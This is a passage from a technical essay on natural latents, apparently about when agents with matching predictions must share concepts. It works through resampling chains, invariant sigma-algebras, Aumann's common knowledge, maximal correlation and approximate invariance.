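A row of identical bits shows that this worry is justified. Suppose n patches in a row all contain the same fair bit, and we describe the row by the first bit and by whether each later bit differs from its left neighbour. This description looks local, since each new variable depends on at most two adjacent patches. But every difference is "no", so the chain conserves nothing, however long the row. The description is also a natural one, since physicists often describe a line of spins by the boundaries between its up and down stretches.

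Translating back isn't local, because recovering the last bit requires the first bit and all the differences in between. A better rule is that we must be able to recover the contents of each patch from new variables at most r patches away. Suppose two regions more than 2r patches apart each determine some fact in the old description. In the new description, the variables within r patches of either region are enough to determine it. These two groups of variables don't overlap, so discarding one variable leaves at least one group complete, and the chain still conserves the fact. Conversely, each new variable must depend only on nearby patches, because otherwise a description could make one patch's noise redundant by copying it to distant places. With both rules, locality seems to protect facts that have many widely separated copies, such as the speed of a gear.

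It does less to answer Lang's objection that a list of pencils presupposes the concept of a pencil. What the chain conserves depends on how someone compiled the list. It conserves colour if the items share an unknown colour, and weight if someone grouped them by weight. To find the concept of a pencil from patches alone, we would first have to pick out the individual objects and then compare them. Wentworth's example starts with the comparison and skips the first step, which is difficult because the same patch may contain part of a pencil in one possible world and air in another.

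### Events of probability zero

A joint distribution determines conditional distributions only up to events of probability zero. Suppose we add a third result, "edge", with probability zero, to the earlier example of the fair coin and its perfect record. The joint distribution doesn't determine what we should draw for the coin when the record reads "edge", because the usual formula divides zero by zero. We have to choose a rule, even though we will almost surely never use it.

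Call a set of states strictly invariant if the chain never enters or leaves it from any state at all, including states of probability zero. Suppose the chain redraws the coin and then the record, and that whenever the coin is on its edge the record reads "edge". Only the old record affects the next state, so every strictly invariant set has the form "the record is one of these". There are then at least three possible rules:

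- If a record of "edge" gives a coin on its edge, each record stays as it is, and all eight sets of records are strictly invariant.
- If it gives heads, the chain moves from "edge" to "heads", and only four sets are strictly invariant.
- If it gives heads or tails at random, "edge" leads to both, and only the empty set and the set of all records are strictly invariant.

With the last rule, the strict definition yields no concept. The almost-sure definition, which ignores events of probability zero, yields the same one bit under all three rules. It depends only on the joint distribution, so it is the right one for the test.

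Moss and Perrone mention that for a large class of deterministic systems, the strict and almost-sure definitions agree about which distributions are ergodic. A resampling chain can differ. Under the random rule for "edge", a state of probability zero can lead to two components and so connect them. This can't happen in a deterministic system, because each state has only one successor.

Strict invariance has also caused mistakes in proofs. Newman (2023), in *Self-conditionally trivial sub-sigma-algebras*, describes an error in a common proof of the ergodic decomposition theorem. The proof conditions the distribution on all the strictly invariant sets. The argument is that once we know which of these sets contain the state, those sets must have conditional probability one and the others zero, which would make the conditional distribution ergodic.

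This is right for any single set, apart from exceptions of total probability zero. But there can be uncountably many strictly invariant sets, each with its own exceptions, and together the exceptions may cover every case. Newman illustrates the problem with a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each number in this range, we can ask whether x equals it. The answers to any finite list of these questions are almost surely all "no", so conditioning on them leaves x uniformly distributed. Conditioning on all the questions is a limit of conditioning on finite lists, so it leaves x uniform too. Yet the answer to one of the questions is "yes", and that answer has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

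Newman notes that for an invertible deterministic system, the faulty argument works only if almost every state is fixed or periodic. The set of all states that come before or after x is strictly invariant. If the conditional distribution gave this set probability one, at least one state in it would have positive probability. Because the distribution is stationary, every state in the set would then have the same probability, so the set would be finite.

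The theorem is still true. Ergodicity requires only that the conditional distribution give every strictly invariant set probability zero or one, and it does, although it may give zero to a set that contains the actual state. *A note on the "conditional triviality" property for regular conditional distributions* (Newman, 2015) characterizes the sigma-algebras that have this weaker zero-one property. Suppose we condition on the sigma-algebra, treat the result as a new prior, and condition on the same sigma-algebra again. The property holds exactly when the final distribution can be written as a single measurable function of the information from both steps.

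Berti and Rigo (2007), in *0–1 laws for regular conditional distributions*, prove that every tail sigma-algebra has the weaker property. The stronger property, that conditioning correctly determines whether each event occurs, requires a countable list of events that generates the whole sigma-algebra, apart from cases of probability zero. The tail events of an infinite sequence of fair coin flips have no such list. For any particular sequence, the event that the flips agree with it from some point on is a tail event. This event has probability zero because only countably many sequences satisfy it, yet it occurs if the particular sequence is the actual one. The tail events therefore determine all but some finite number of flips if we include events of probability zero, but they determine nothing if we ignore those events, which is the sensible answer for independent flips.

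Ignoring these events takes care, because the formula for 𝓘 adds every event of probability zero, and Berti and Rigo show that such additions can destroy even the weaker property. Let x and y be independent normal variables, and condition on x together with all events of probability zero. If x is 1.3, the event "x is 1.3 and y is at least zero" has conditional probability one half. Yet this event is among those we conditioned on, because its original probability was zero.

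We can avoid this by conditioning on the component label instead of the full list of events. Ensarguet and Perrone prove that for a random process on any reasonably well-behaved space, the almost surely invariant sigma-algebra is equivalent to a single variable that also takes values in a well-behaved space. We can encode that variable as a real number whose binary digits give the answers to a countable list of yes-or-no questions. Conditioning on it settles all the questions at once, with probability one.

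### Names, scales and distances

By the same equivalence, a variable and any one-to-one renaming of its values generate the same sigma-algebra. We can assign k labels to k components in k! ways, which gives 2 ways for the two blocks in the earlier tables and 5,040 for the seven components of the hats. Alice and Bob may therefore agree completely about what the chain conserves even if Alice stores 0 wherever Bob stores 1.

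This does little harm when there are finitely many components, because the components are sets of states that both agents can observe. Alice can learn Bob's labels from one example of each component except the last, which she can work out by elimination. Six examples are enough for the hats.

A continuous quantity is harder, because a sigma-algebra contains no distances. Suppose Alice stores the length of a stick in metres, and Bob stores the same number with its first and second decimal digits swapped, its third and fourth swapped, and so on. The two codes generate the same sigma-algebra. Alice's 0.1999 and 0.2000 differ by a tenth of a millimetre, but Bob's codes for them are 0.9199 and 0.0200. Examples of nearby lengths won't help Alice predict Bob's next code unless she guesses the rule. Even a rule she knows may take too much computation to apply, as with the one-way permutation.

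The sigma-algebra also gives no reason to prefer a gear's speed and temperature to combinations of the two. The reviewers point out that such combinations are also functions of redundant information. For example, the sum and difference of the two numbers, in fixed units, generate the same sigma-algebra as the speed and temperature. The same problem arises with four equally likely components: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The three ways to divide them into two pairs are by colour, by shape, and by grouping red squares with blue circles and red circles with blue squares. The sigma-algebra contains all three divisions and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

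The joint distribution can supply some of the missing structure. Each component has its own distribution over the observed variables, so we can call two components close if they make similar predictions. For example, coins with biases of 0.30 and 0.31 differ by only 0.01 in their probability of heads. By this measure, nearby lengths are close whichever code Bob uses. But the measure works only if we limit how many observations we compare. Over an infinite sequence of flips, the two coins are as different as possible, because their long-run frequencies distinguish them with certainty. Comparisons of neural networks that align their representations up to a rotation also assume distances, which a sigma-algebra does not contain.

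### Order, weights and blocks

The order and frequency of the redraws don't affect which events a chain conserves, as long as it keeps redrawing every variable from its exact conditional distribution. The earlier proof for equal weights also works for unequal ones, provided they are all positive. If the coin has weight zero, so that we never redraw it, the chain conserves how it fell even if the record is unreliable.

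There are also limits on how much the order can change the speed of forgetting. For chains that conserve nothing, *Solidarity of Gibbs Samplers* proves that either every order has a spectral gap or none does. A spectral gap roughly means that, in the long run, what remains of any forecast shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step. If the gap for random order shrinks with the number of variables d like d^(−β), the gap for any fixed order shrinks no faster than d^(−(2β+2)). Mak and Hobert cite a result that with two variables, strict alternation is always faster than random choice. With more variables, neither method is always faster.

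All this assumes that the conditional distributions come from a single joint distribution. A learned model that predicts each variable separately may not satisfy this assumption. As an extreme example, suppose the model's rule for the coin is to copy the record, while its rule for the record is to write the opposite of the coin. No joint distribution fits both rules. If we redraw the coin and the record in turn, the record flips every round, so anyone who counts the rounds can recover its original value. If we choose at random which one to redraw, we lose track of the number of flips and eventually retain no information about the original value. With these inconsistent rules, whether that one bit survives depends only on the order of the redraws.

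Block size matters even with exact conditionals, as the three groupings of the parity bits showed. When the blocks don't overlap, choosing them is the same as choosing the variables. Larger blocks usually make the chain converge faster, but Mak and Hobert mention examples with normal distributions in which blocking slows convergence.

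## From shared invariants to concepts shared between agents

Nothing so far implies that any agent has concepts for the facts that a resampling chain conserves. That conclusion requires assumptions about agents, and the theorems about natural latents use a suitable set of them.

### The argument

Alice and Bob each have a model of the same observables, with a latent variable that explains them. The argument has three premises:

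1. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of the observables.
2. They divide the observables into the same variables X₁, …, Xₙ.
3. Each agent's latent is a mediator between these variables in that agent's own model.

Under Wentworth and Lorell's premises, every event the resampling chain conserves is a function of Alice's latent and also of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell draw a conclusion about natural latents, but the result about invariant events follows from the same premises by standard probability theory.

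For a finite system, the proof uses the graph of possible states. Given a value λ of Alice's latent, the observables are independent, so the possible states form a box containing every combination of the values still possible for each variable. We can get from any state in the box to any other by changing one variable at a time without leaving the box. All these states therefore lie in the same ergodic component, so λ determines the component label K.

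The conclusion also holds when the variables have infinitely many values. Let f be 1 if an invariant event A happens and 0 if it doesn't. The variables other than X₁ determine whether A happens, so averaging f over X₁ doesn't change f, and the same is true of every other variable. Given λ, the variables are independent, so we can average over them one after another. After we average over all n variables, the result doesn't depend on any of them, but it still equals f. So f is constant given λ, which means that λ determines whether A happens. With infinitely many variables, Kolmogorov's zero-one law gives the same result for tail events.

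The premises guarantee nothing more than this. Bob's latent could be a complete record of every variable except one, Xᵢ. Such a record is a mediator because once we know it, only Xᵢ is uncertain, so the variables are conditionally independent. A fact that every possible mediator contains must therefore be recoverable from the remaining variables whichever single variable we leave out. The chain conserves exactly these facts, so the invariant sigma-algebra is the information that all possible mediators have in common. Nobody seems to have published this statement, but it follows from the formula for 𝓘.

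Two agents can have quite different latents for the second of the two earlier tables, where X₁ and X₂ tend to match inside the first block. Alice might believe that in this block each variable copies a hidden fair bit with an error rate of about 9%. Bob might believe that a third of the time both variables are 1, a third of the time both are 2, and the rest of the time they are independent. These theories make identical predictions, and both latents determine which block the state is in. But neither latent is a function of the other. Within the block, Bob's latent has three equally likely values and Alice's has two, and no function can turn three equally likely values into two equally likely values, or two values into three.

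The argument also applies to the three bits with an even sum. A box that contains no impossible states can contain only one state, so every mediator determines all three bits. Alice and Bob then share the entire state, even if it is random noise. The premise about mediators is demanding here, because an agent has to store nine bits to explain all the dependence among ten bits with an even sum. To explain only the dependence between the first five and the last five, it needs to store only one bit, the parity of either group. A coarser division of the observables therefore lets agents store less, but it also guarantees less about what they share.

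### Natural latents and translation

A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and strongly redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any chunk with enough molecules gives nearly the same temperature. Collisions scramble most other information, so well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

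Their first theorem is that a mediator determines every strongly redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and let Λ′ be strongly redundant. Given Λ, the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent, and each determines Λ′. So Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ determines Λ′. Since every strongly redundant variable is also weakly redundant, the theorem is a special case of the result for invariant events.

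Every mediator therefore determines a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest strongly redundant variable, because it determines every other strongly redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they can differ only in the labels of their values.

The second theorem is about translation. Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of Bob's. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, only that it is a mediator and that his predictions match hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. If it is natural, the first theorem provides the guarantee. For the converse, they observe that Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each is trivially a mediator between the two. Alice's latent must then be a function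 of X₁ and a function of X₂, which makes it strongly redundant. The theorem must assume that Alice's latent is a mediator, because a constant is a function of any latent Bob might use but carries no information about X₁ and X₂.

With more than two observables, strong redundancy is more than Alice needs. The queen's position among the three face-down cards isn't strongly redundant, but the chain conserves it, so every mediator between the cards must determine it. In general, a latent that is both a mediator and weakly redundant must be the component label K, up to relabeling, because every mediator determines K and K determines every weakly redundant latent. Alice can therefore guarantee a translation of her whole latent only if K is a mediator. If K isn't, as in the second table, she can still guarantee a translation of K.

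Earlier versions of the theory used a looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, which requires any two of X₁, X₂ and the latent to be independent given the third. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* notes that this is relatively easy to test for in data, by looking for three variables that each mediate between the other two. But such a latent can contain irrelevant information. In the first table, the block label together with an unrelated coin flip meets the definition, and Bob can't recover the flip if his latent leaves it out.

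In the exact case we can always remove the excess. The definition implies that

P(Λ | x₁) = P(Λ | x₁, x₂) = P(Λ | x₂)

for every possible pair of values. Our beliefs about Λ are therefore the same whichever observable we look at, so they depend only on K. Since Λ also determines K, the observables have the same distribution given Λ as given K. They are independent given Λ, so they are independent given K, and K is an ordinary natural latent. The approximate case is much harder.

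Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to science. A researcher whose concepts are natural latents can expect them to survive a change of theory, as long as the new theory makes the same predictions as the old one about two parts of the world and its latents explain all the dependence between those parts. The researcher doesn't need to know anything else about the new theory. The guarantee covers only predictions that the old theory got right, just as general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity only in the appropriate limit.

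### Agents who disagree about probabilities

Two real agents will almost never agree on every probability, but in a finite system they don't have to. The proof with boxes depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities. If Alice and Bob agree about which combinations can occur, their chains have the same components, and each agent's latent determines the same label.

Suppose Alice believes the first table and Bob believes the second. They disagree about how X₁ and X₂ are related inside the first block, but both think that only the eight cells in the two blocks are possible. The block label is a natural latent for Alice but not for Bob. Bob's latent must still determine the label, so he can translate Alice's concept. They could disagree about all eight probabilities without affecting this result.

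Requiring agents to agree about what is possible is still demanding. If Bob gives a probability of one in a trillion to the combination of row 1 and column 3, his graph has a single component and the exact guarantee no longer holds. A cautious agent may give positive probability to every observation it can describe. Then its chain conserves nothing, however confident the agent is about the blocks, and we need an approximate version of the argument.

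In infinite systems, even small differences between models can matter. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that if two probability models of an infinite sequence of independent variables allow the same values for each variable, then either they assign probability zero to the same events, or some event has probability one in the first model and zero in the second.

Suppose Alice and Bob give probabilities of heads that differ by dₙ on flip n, and all these probabilities stay well away from zero and one. Kakutani's condition for agreement is then that

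d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

is finite. If Alice's probability is always 0.50 and Bob's is always 0.51, the sum is infinite, as it must be for coins with different long-run frequencies. If the difference on flip n is 0.1/n, the sum is about 0.016 and they agree about which events have probability zero. If it is 0.1/√n, the sum is infinite again, even though the disagreement about any one flip eventually becomes negligible.

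This undermines the practice of ignoring events of probability zero, because Alice and Bob no longer ignore the same ones. Suppose Alice thinks a coin's bias is either 0.30 or 0.70, and Bob thinks it is either 0.31 or 0.71. Both should be able to understand "this coin mostly lands heads". For Alice, that event is the same as "the long-run proportion of heads is 0.70", since they differ only with probability zero. But Bob gives the second event probability zero. They share a concept, but Alice can't identify it from her own model alone, because the two events are equivalent under her model.

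Learning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Two agents who each estimate a coin's bias from n flips will typically disagree by about 1/√n, and they would need roughly n more flips to notice the difference. So their models are nearly interchangeable for predicting sequences much shorter than n, but not for predicting infinite ones.

A bigger difference in ability can also make agents' concepts differ. One commenter on the theory imagined a room that started cold on one side and warm on the other, then reached a uniform temperature. From that starting state, the air could have reached only a small fraction of the arrangements with that final temperature. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore find relations between two chunks of air that we can't, and temperature wouldn't be a mediator in its model. The observer's latents would still have to determine the temperature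 if both chunks reveal it, but our latents could leave out much of what the observer knows.

### Why an agent would have a mediator

Wentworth and Lorell justify the premise about mediators by saying that people who build models usually want their latents to explain all the interactions between observables. The premise is about the agent's model, so the latent doesn't have to correspond to anything real. But some agents may predict well without an explicit theory, and it isn't obvious that the premise applies to them.

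For an agent that predicts from memory, we can derive the premise from its performance. Suppose the agent sees X₁, stores some memory M of it, and later predicts X₂ from M alone. If it predicts as well as it could have with X₁ still in view, then

P(X₂ | M) = P(X₂ | X₁).

Once we know the memory M, X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂ any further, so M is a mediator. M must therefore contain everything the chain conserves between X₁ and X₂, however the agent arrived at M.

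In the first table, the agent has to remember only the block, which takes 0.971 bits. In the second, it also has to remember whether it saw row 1 or row 2, for a total of about 1.57 bits. If Bob sees the column first and has to predict the row, he needs to distinguish columns 1 and 2 instead. When the state is in the first block, Alice's memory and Bob's disagree one time in six, but they always agree about the block.

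The same reasoning supports Wentworth and Lorell's informal case for convergence. They expect systems that must pass predictions through a narrow channel to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator. They expect the same of systems that must cope with losing any single input, because a natural latent is also the largest strongly redundant variable. Both arguments assume that the system needs to make all the relevant predictions about its environment, and neither is a theorem about what a particular learning process will find.

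### Agents who see different things

Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to each have observables the other lacks, as long as they agree about the ones used in the argument. If Alice sees patches 1 to 100 of a gear and Bob sees patches 51 to 150, we can apply the argument to the 50 patches they both see. But we can't apply it if Alice sees only X₁ and Bob sees only X₂, because they have no observables in common.

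For that case we can use a theory from economics. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, studied common knowledge between two people. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann divides the possible states into cells separately for each person, who knows only which of their cells contains the true state. A state is reachable from the true one if a sequence of overlapping cells, alternating between the two people, connects them. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every reachable state.

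This is the resampling chain in another form. If Alice sees X₁ and Bob sees X₂, moving within one of Alice's cells changes X₂ but not X₁, as the chain does when it redraws X₂. Moving within one of Bob's cells corresponds to redrawing X₁. The states reachable from a given state are therefore those in its ergodic component, and the component label is exactly what Alice and Bob have as common knowledge. In either table, if Alice sees row 1 and Bob sees column 1, it is common knowledge that the state is in the first block, but not which of the block's four cells it is in.

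With more variables, the chain corresponds to a puzzle in which each person can see every hat but their own. In the earlier example of six people at a round table, redrawing one person's hat moves the chain among the arrangements that person can't rule out. If the arrangement is one of the six frozen ones, everyone can work out their own colour, and the whole arrangement is common knowledge. Otherwise, the only common knowledge beyond the rules is that the arrangement isn't frozen. If each person could see only their own hat, common knowledge would instead consist of the strongly redundant facts, and this example has none.

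Aumann's theorem is that if two people start with the same prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Suppose Alice's probability for the event is q in each of her cells within a component. The probability of the event given the component is an average of her probabilities in those cells, so it is also q. The same calculation with Bob's cells shows that his probability equals the probability given the component, so it is q too.

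Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Alice can tell whether the state is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}, and Bob can tell only whether it is δ. If the true state is α, Alice gives the event "the state is α or δ" a probability of one half and Bob gives it one third. Each knows the other's probability, but Bob can't rule out γ, and in that state Alice wouldn't know his. All four states are reachable from one another, so the corresponding chain has one component and conserves nothing.

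In *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, Samet (1998) explicitly connects common knowledge with Markov chains. He treats a person's beliefs in each state as the probabilities of where a chain moves next. One person states their expectation of a quantity, the other states their expectation of that answer, and they continue in turn. In Aumann's example, Bob starts by giving an event a probability of 1/3. Alice's expectation of Bob's answer is also 1/3, Bob's expectation of hers is 4/9, and their next answers are 4/9 from Alice and 13/27 from Bob. The answers approach 1/2, the event's probability before either of them learned anything.

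These steps are the alternating projections from the earlier convergence proof. With a common prior, the limit is the expectation given the component label. Morris (2002), in *Notes on Iterated Expectations*, describes this limit as the expectation given public information.

Samet's theorem also covers people without a common prior. Samet assumes that there are finitely many states and that each person always gives the true state a positive probability. The iterated expectations then converge for any number of people, in any order that keeps returning to everyone, and the limit is common knowledge. For a state space with a single component, he proves that the people have a common prior exactly when, for every quantity, the limit is the same in every order. *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (Hellman, 2011) extends the result to certain infinite state spaces using running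 averages of the expectations.

Suppose Alice sees a coin and thinks its written record is right with probability 0.9, whichever side the coin shows. Bob sees only the record and thinks it is right with probability 0.1, whichever side it records. If we take their expectations alternately, the value stays at 0.9 when we start with Alice's probability that the coin and record match, and at 0.1 when we start with Bob's. They have no common prior, and it is common knowledge that they disagree. Yet they agree about which states are possible, so they agree about which facts are common knowledge.

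Aumann's approach doesn't need agents to see the same variables or to have mediators. But it identifies what they know about the present state, and an agent can have a concept without knowing its value. Wentworth's example is the typical genome of a species of tree. Long before anyone could sequence it, people could infer that something made these trees so similar. The genome was a variable in their model of the world, but none of them knew its value, so it couldn't be common knowledge.

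### Goals and limited agents

An agent doesn't have to predict everything in its environment. In the first table, suppose an agent sees X₁ and cares only whether X₂ is odd. X₂ is odd with probability one half in both blocks, so the agent can predict this as well as possible without any memory. It has no use for the block label, even though the label is an exact natural latent. The premise about mediators fails because the agent doesn't need to explain most of the dependence between the variables.

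Wentworth has argued that goals matter less than they seem to. Suppose someone wants to predict where one particular molecule in a gas will be much later. Collisions amplify the slightest measurement error, so pressure, temperature and volume contain nearly all the useful information in the earlier measurements. But the other participant in that discussion pointed out that the pressure may provide almost no information about where the molecule is. Someone with this goal could then ignore the pressure too, because a summary that contains all the useful information about a question may still contain very little.

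Wentworth's other reply seems stronger. Some agents find out what they need only late, like players who learn a game's winning conditions near the end. These agents have a reason to learn whatever is broadly useful, and to be able to learn new concepts as needed. Wentworth thinks humans have this ability and expects any AI capable enough to be dangerous to have it too. One commenter replied that learning another agent's concept may require learning many others first, which could take more time or memory than an agent has.

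*Natural Abstractions* attributes to the theory the weaker claim that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One system might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, while neither tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. This claim seems more plausible than complete convergence, but it doesn't guarantee that any two agents share a concept, because two subsets of the same abstractions need not overlap.

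Goals could also produce concepts that other agents have no independent reason to learn. An agent that had never encountered Jewish dietary law would probably not develop the concept of kosher food, but an agent that wanted to predict what observant Jews eat would need something close to it. The concept helps predict people even if it doesn't help predict animals, so whether another agent learns it depends on whether its observables include people.

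The argument proves that K is a function of each agent's latent, but not that the agent can compute K. Computing it is easy for the six hats, but it can be hard when thousands of people wear hats of four colours and an arbitrary network specifies which pairs must differ. Deciding whether one permitted arrangement can be turned into another by changing one hat at a time is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. An agent could therefore store the complete arrangement, which determines the component, and still have no practical way to identify the component.

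Temperature is much easier to estimate. But restricting the test to facts that are easy to compute from the observables wouldn't guarantee that the agent can easily compute them, because it has to use its own latent. The theorems don't rule out a latent that is scrambled like the output of the one-way permutation.

### Shared concepts that the chain forgets

Agents can also share a concept that isn't invariant. In the example of the coin whose record is wrong 10% of the time, Alice and Bob could both use the result of the flip as their latent. They would then have exactly the same concept, and it would mediate between the coin and the record. Yet the chain eventually loses the information about the flip, because the premises would also allow Bob to use the record.

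If we had a joint distribution over Alice's and Bob's latents, we could run the resampling chain on the latents and find everything they have exactly in common. This chain would conserve the flip in this example and, when the premises hold, everything that the chain over the observables conserves. But this requires access to both agents' internals, which researchers have when they compare two neural networks.

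Many concepts are probably shared for reasons that have little to do with redundancy in the environment. Victorians had a detailed concept of politeness because they taught it to one another, and an outsider would struggle to learn it from a few examples. Similar brains may also lead people to choose the same explanation from many adequate ones. A null result on the test therefore shows only that agreement on predictions and the use of mediators don't guarantee a shared concept. By the converse argument, for any fact that the chain forgets, some mediator fails to determine it. But that mediator may be a record of every variable except one, which few agents would have the memory or the motive to keep. A further premise about which latents agents prefer could rule out such mediators and guarantee more shared concepts.

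## Noise and approximate invariance

The exact test gives the same result for a record that is wrong half the time and for one that is wrong once in a trillion flips. Either way, every combination of coin and record is possible, so the chain has a single component and conserves nothing. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* informally allows for some error. In its example of redrawing genomes one at a time, Wentworth expects the process to conserve highly redundant information, with "approximately-zero loss" at each step. But these losses add up over infinitely many redraws, so an approximate test has to measure how fast they accumulate.

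### Decay rates

Suppose a fair coin and its record disagree with probability e, and one sweep redraws the coin given the record and then the record given the coin. Write heads as 1 and tails as −1. After t sweeps, the correlation between the coin and its starting value is

(1 − 2e)^(2t),

because 2t imperfect copies separate the two. At e = 0.1, this falls to about 0.01 after 10 sweeps. At e = 0.001, it takes about 173 sweeps to halve. For small e the half-life is roughly 0.17/e sweeps, so a record that is wrong once in a trillion flips preserves the result for about 170 billion sweeps.

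For any e strictly between 0 and 1, the invariant sigma-algebra contains only trivial events, but the half-life changes smoothly with e. This suggests ranking functions by how slowly they decay under the chain, instead of asking which ones the chain conserves.

For a chain that redraws its variables in random order, Tf is the forecast of f after one step. An eigenfunction is a function that a step only rescales, so that Tf = λf, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. T is an average of projections, so every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1. In a finite system, we can write any function as a sum of eigenfunctions, and t steps multiply each one by its λᵗ. Constant functions always have eigenvalue 1. If the second-largest eigenvalue is also 1, the chain conserves some nonconstant function. If it is 0.9999, no nonconstant function is conserved exactly, but some function takes about 7,000 steps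 to halve.

The resampling chain for the coin and its record has three eigenfunctions besides the constants. The sum of the coin and the record has eigenvalue 1 − e, and their difference has eigenvalue e. The indicator that they agree, minus its mean, has eigenvalue 0, because after any redraw they agree with probability 1 − e, whatever their previous values.

An eigenvalue close to 1 can also be an artifact of the number of variables. A chain on 1,000 independent coins has a second eigenvalue of 0.999 just because it resamples each coin about once every 1,000 steps. With n variables, the baseline should therefore be 1 − 1/n, the eigenvalue for a variable independent of the others.

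The second earlier table shows how the ranking can recover a lost component label. Suppose that one time in a thousand, we draw X₁ and X₂ independently, with the same individual probabilities as before. Every cell is now possible, so the exact test finds nothing. But if we redraw X₁ and X₂ in turn, the block label has a half-life of about 346 sweeps, compared with less than one sweep for the tendency of X₁ and X₂ to match inside the first block. Any cut-off between these half-lives would pick out the block label. In general, if a system has k components with only rare moves between them, k − 1 independent functions besides the constants decay slowly, so we can estimate k by counting these functions and adding one.

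### Maximal correlation

For two variables redrawn in turn, the slowest decay rate depends on a standard measure of dependence called maximal correlation. It is the highest correlation we can get by choosing a function of each variable:

ρ(X, Y) = max corr(f(X), g(Y)).

Suppose g(Y) has mean zero and standard deviation one. The function of X that correlates best with g(Y) is its forecast E[g(Y) | X], and the correlation equals the forecast's standard deviation. Since ρ is the maximal correlation between functions of X and functions of Y, redrawing Y given X leaves a forecast with standard deviation at most ρ, and a full sweep reduces this to at most ρ². The best choice of g attains this limit. In terms of alternating projections, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the subspace of functions of X and the subspace of functions of Y, with constants removed.

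If the variables take finitely many values, ρ = 1 exactly when some nonconstant f(X) equals some g(Y) with probability one. This is Wentworth's deterministic constraint, so the exact theory is the special case where the maximal correlation is 1. For the coin and its record, ρ is 1 − 2e if they usually agree.

In 1975, Hans Witsenhausen proved that collecting more independent pairs doesn't raise the maximal correlation. Suppose Alice sees a million coins and Bob sees a million records, one for each coin, with independent errors. The maximal correlation between the two lists is the same as for a single coin and its record. If Alice and Bob each compute a fair bit from their own list without communicating, their bits disagree with probability at least (1 − ρ)/2, which is e. They can reach this minimum by using only the first coin and its record.

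Many noisy copies of a fact preserve it much better than a few do. Suppose Alice has 25 records of one coin flip and Bob has another 25, and each record is independently wrong 10% of the time. If Alice and Bob each take a majority vote of their own records, they disagree only about once in three million flips. A chain that alternately redraws Alice's whole list and Bob's whole list would take more than 500,000 sweeps to lose half its correlation with the original vote. Similarly, large chunks of a gear or a dog can nearly determine a fact that no small part determines reliably.

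### Sets the chain rarely leaves

A slowly decaying function usually corresponds to an event that the chain rarely enters or leaves. Consider all the events with probability at most one half, and let Φ be the smallest probability of leaving such an event in one step, given that it holds. A version of an inequality that Jeff Cheeger proved in geometry in 1970 then relates Φ to the second eigenvalue:

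Φ²/2 ≤ 1 − λ₂ ≤ 2Φ.

For example, if λ₂ = 0.9999, the chain leaves some such event in at most about 1.4% of steps. Conversely, if the chain leaves some event in only one step in a million, λ₂ is at least 0.999998.

Allowing approximate invariance handles the example of Berti and colleagues in which a thin strip joins two quarters of a square. If the strip's width is a thousandth of the square's side, the chain crosses between the two regions only about once in a thousand sweeps, so the starting region is nearly invariant. Samples can't rule out a sufficiently thin strip, but they can show that any strip must be thin, and an approximate test requires only that.

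### What the approximation costs

Someone has to choose the cut-off, and there may be no natural one in the data. Suppose two groups of measurements give estimates of a stick's length that are jointly normal with correlation 0.99. The slowest function, the estimate itself, has a half-life of about 34 sweeps. The quadratic function has half that half-life, the cubic has a third, and the later ones continue the pattern without any obvious gap. A cut-off at ten sweeps keeps three functions, and a cut-off at five keeps six. The additional functions distinguish finer differences in length, so the choice of cut-off determines the precision.

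Correlation decays faster for yes-or-no events about the length, such as whether it is above average, than for the length itself. Each sweep reduces the correlation with the starting length by only 2%, but about 6% of sweeps move the estimated length across the average, because it is often close to the average.

Near-invariant events also don't form a sigma-algebra. Consider 1,000 independent coins, each with a record that is wrong once in a thousand flips. Each coin takes 173 sweeps to lose half its correlation with its starting value. But the parity of the total number of heads loses 98% of its correlation in one sweep, because errors in different coins accumulate. A sigma-algebra that contains the event "coin i is heads" for every i must also contain the event that the total is even. We can list near-invariant events, but we can't treat the list as a body of information, because combinations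 of events on it may not be near-invariant.

The order of the redraws also matters more, because it affects how quickly the chain loses information about its starting state. For the coin and record with small e, the chain loses it roughly twice as fast under strict alternation as under random choice.

Finally, a natural latent is no longer unique up to relabeling. Suppose Λ is an approximate mediator between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is approximately redundant. Then

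H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

To see why, suppose we know both Λ and X₁. At most H(Λ′ | X₁) bits of uncertainty about Λ′ then remain. The rest of H(Λ′ | Λ) is information that Λ′ shares with X₁ given Λ. This is at most the information that X₂ shares with X₁ given Λ, plus H(Λ′ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when we know X₂. If all three errors are zero, Λ determines Λ′, as in the exact theorem.

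*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* concludes that such latents are approximately unique up to isomorphism, and defines "approximately determined" as having a conditional entropy close to zero. It leaves open whether some function then gives the right value with high probability. For variables with finitely many values, one does, because a standard inequality limits the best guess's probability of error to half the conditional entropy in bits. If each of the three errors is 0.01 bits, someone who knows Λ can guess Λ′ with at most a 1.5% chance of error. The guarantee is weak for rare events, since two latents can nearly always agree and still differ completely about an event that happens once in a million cases.

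### Redrawing every variable once

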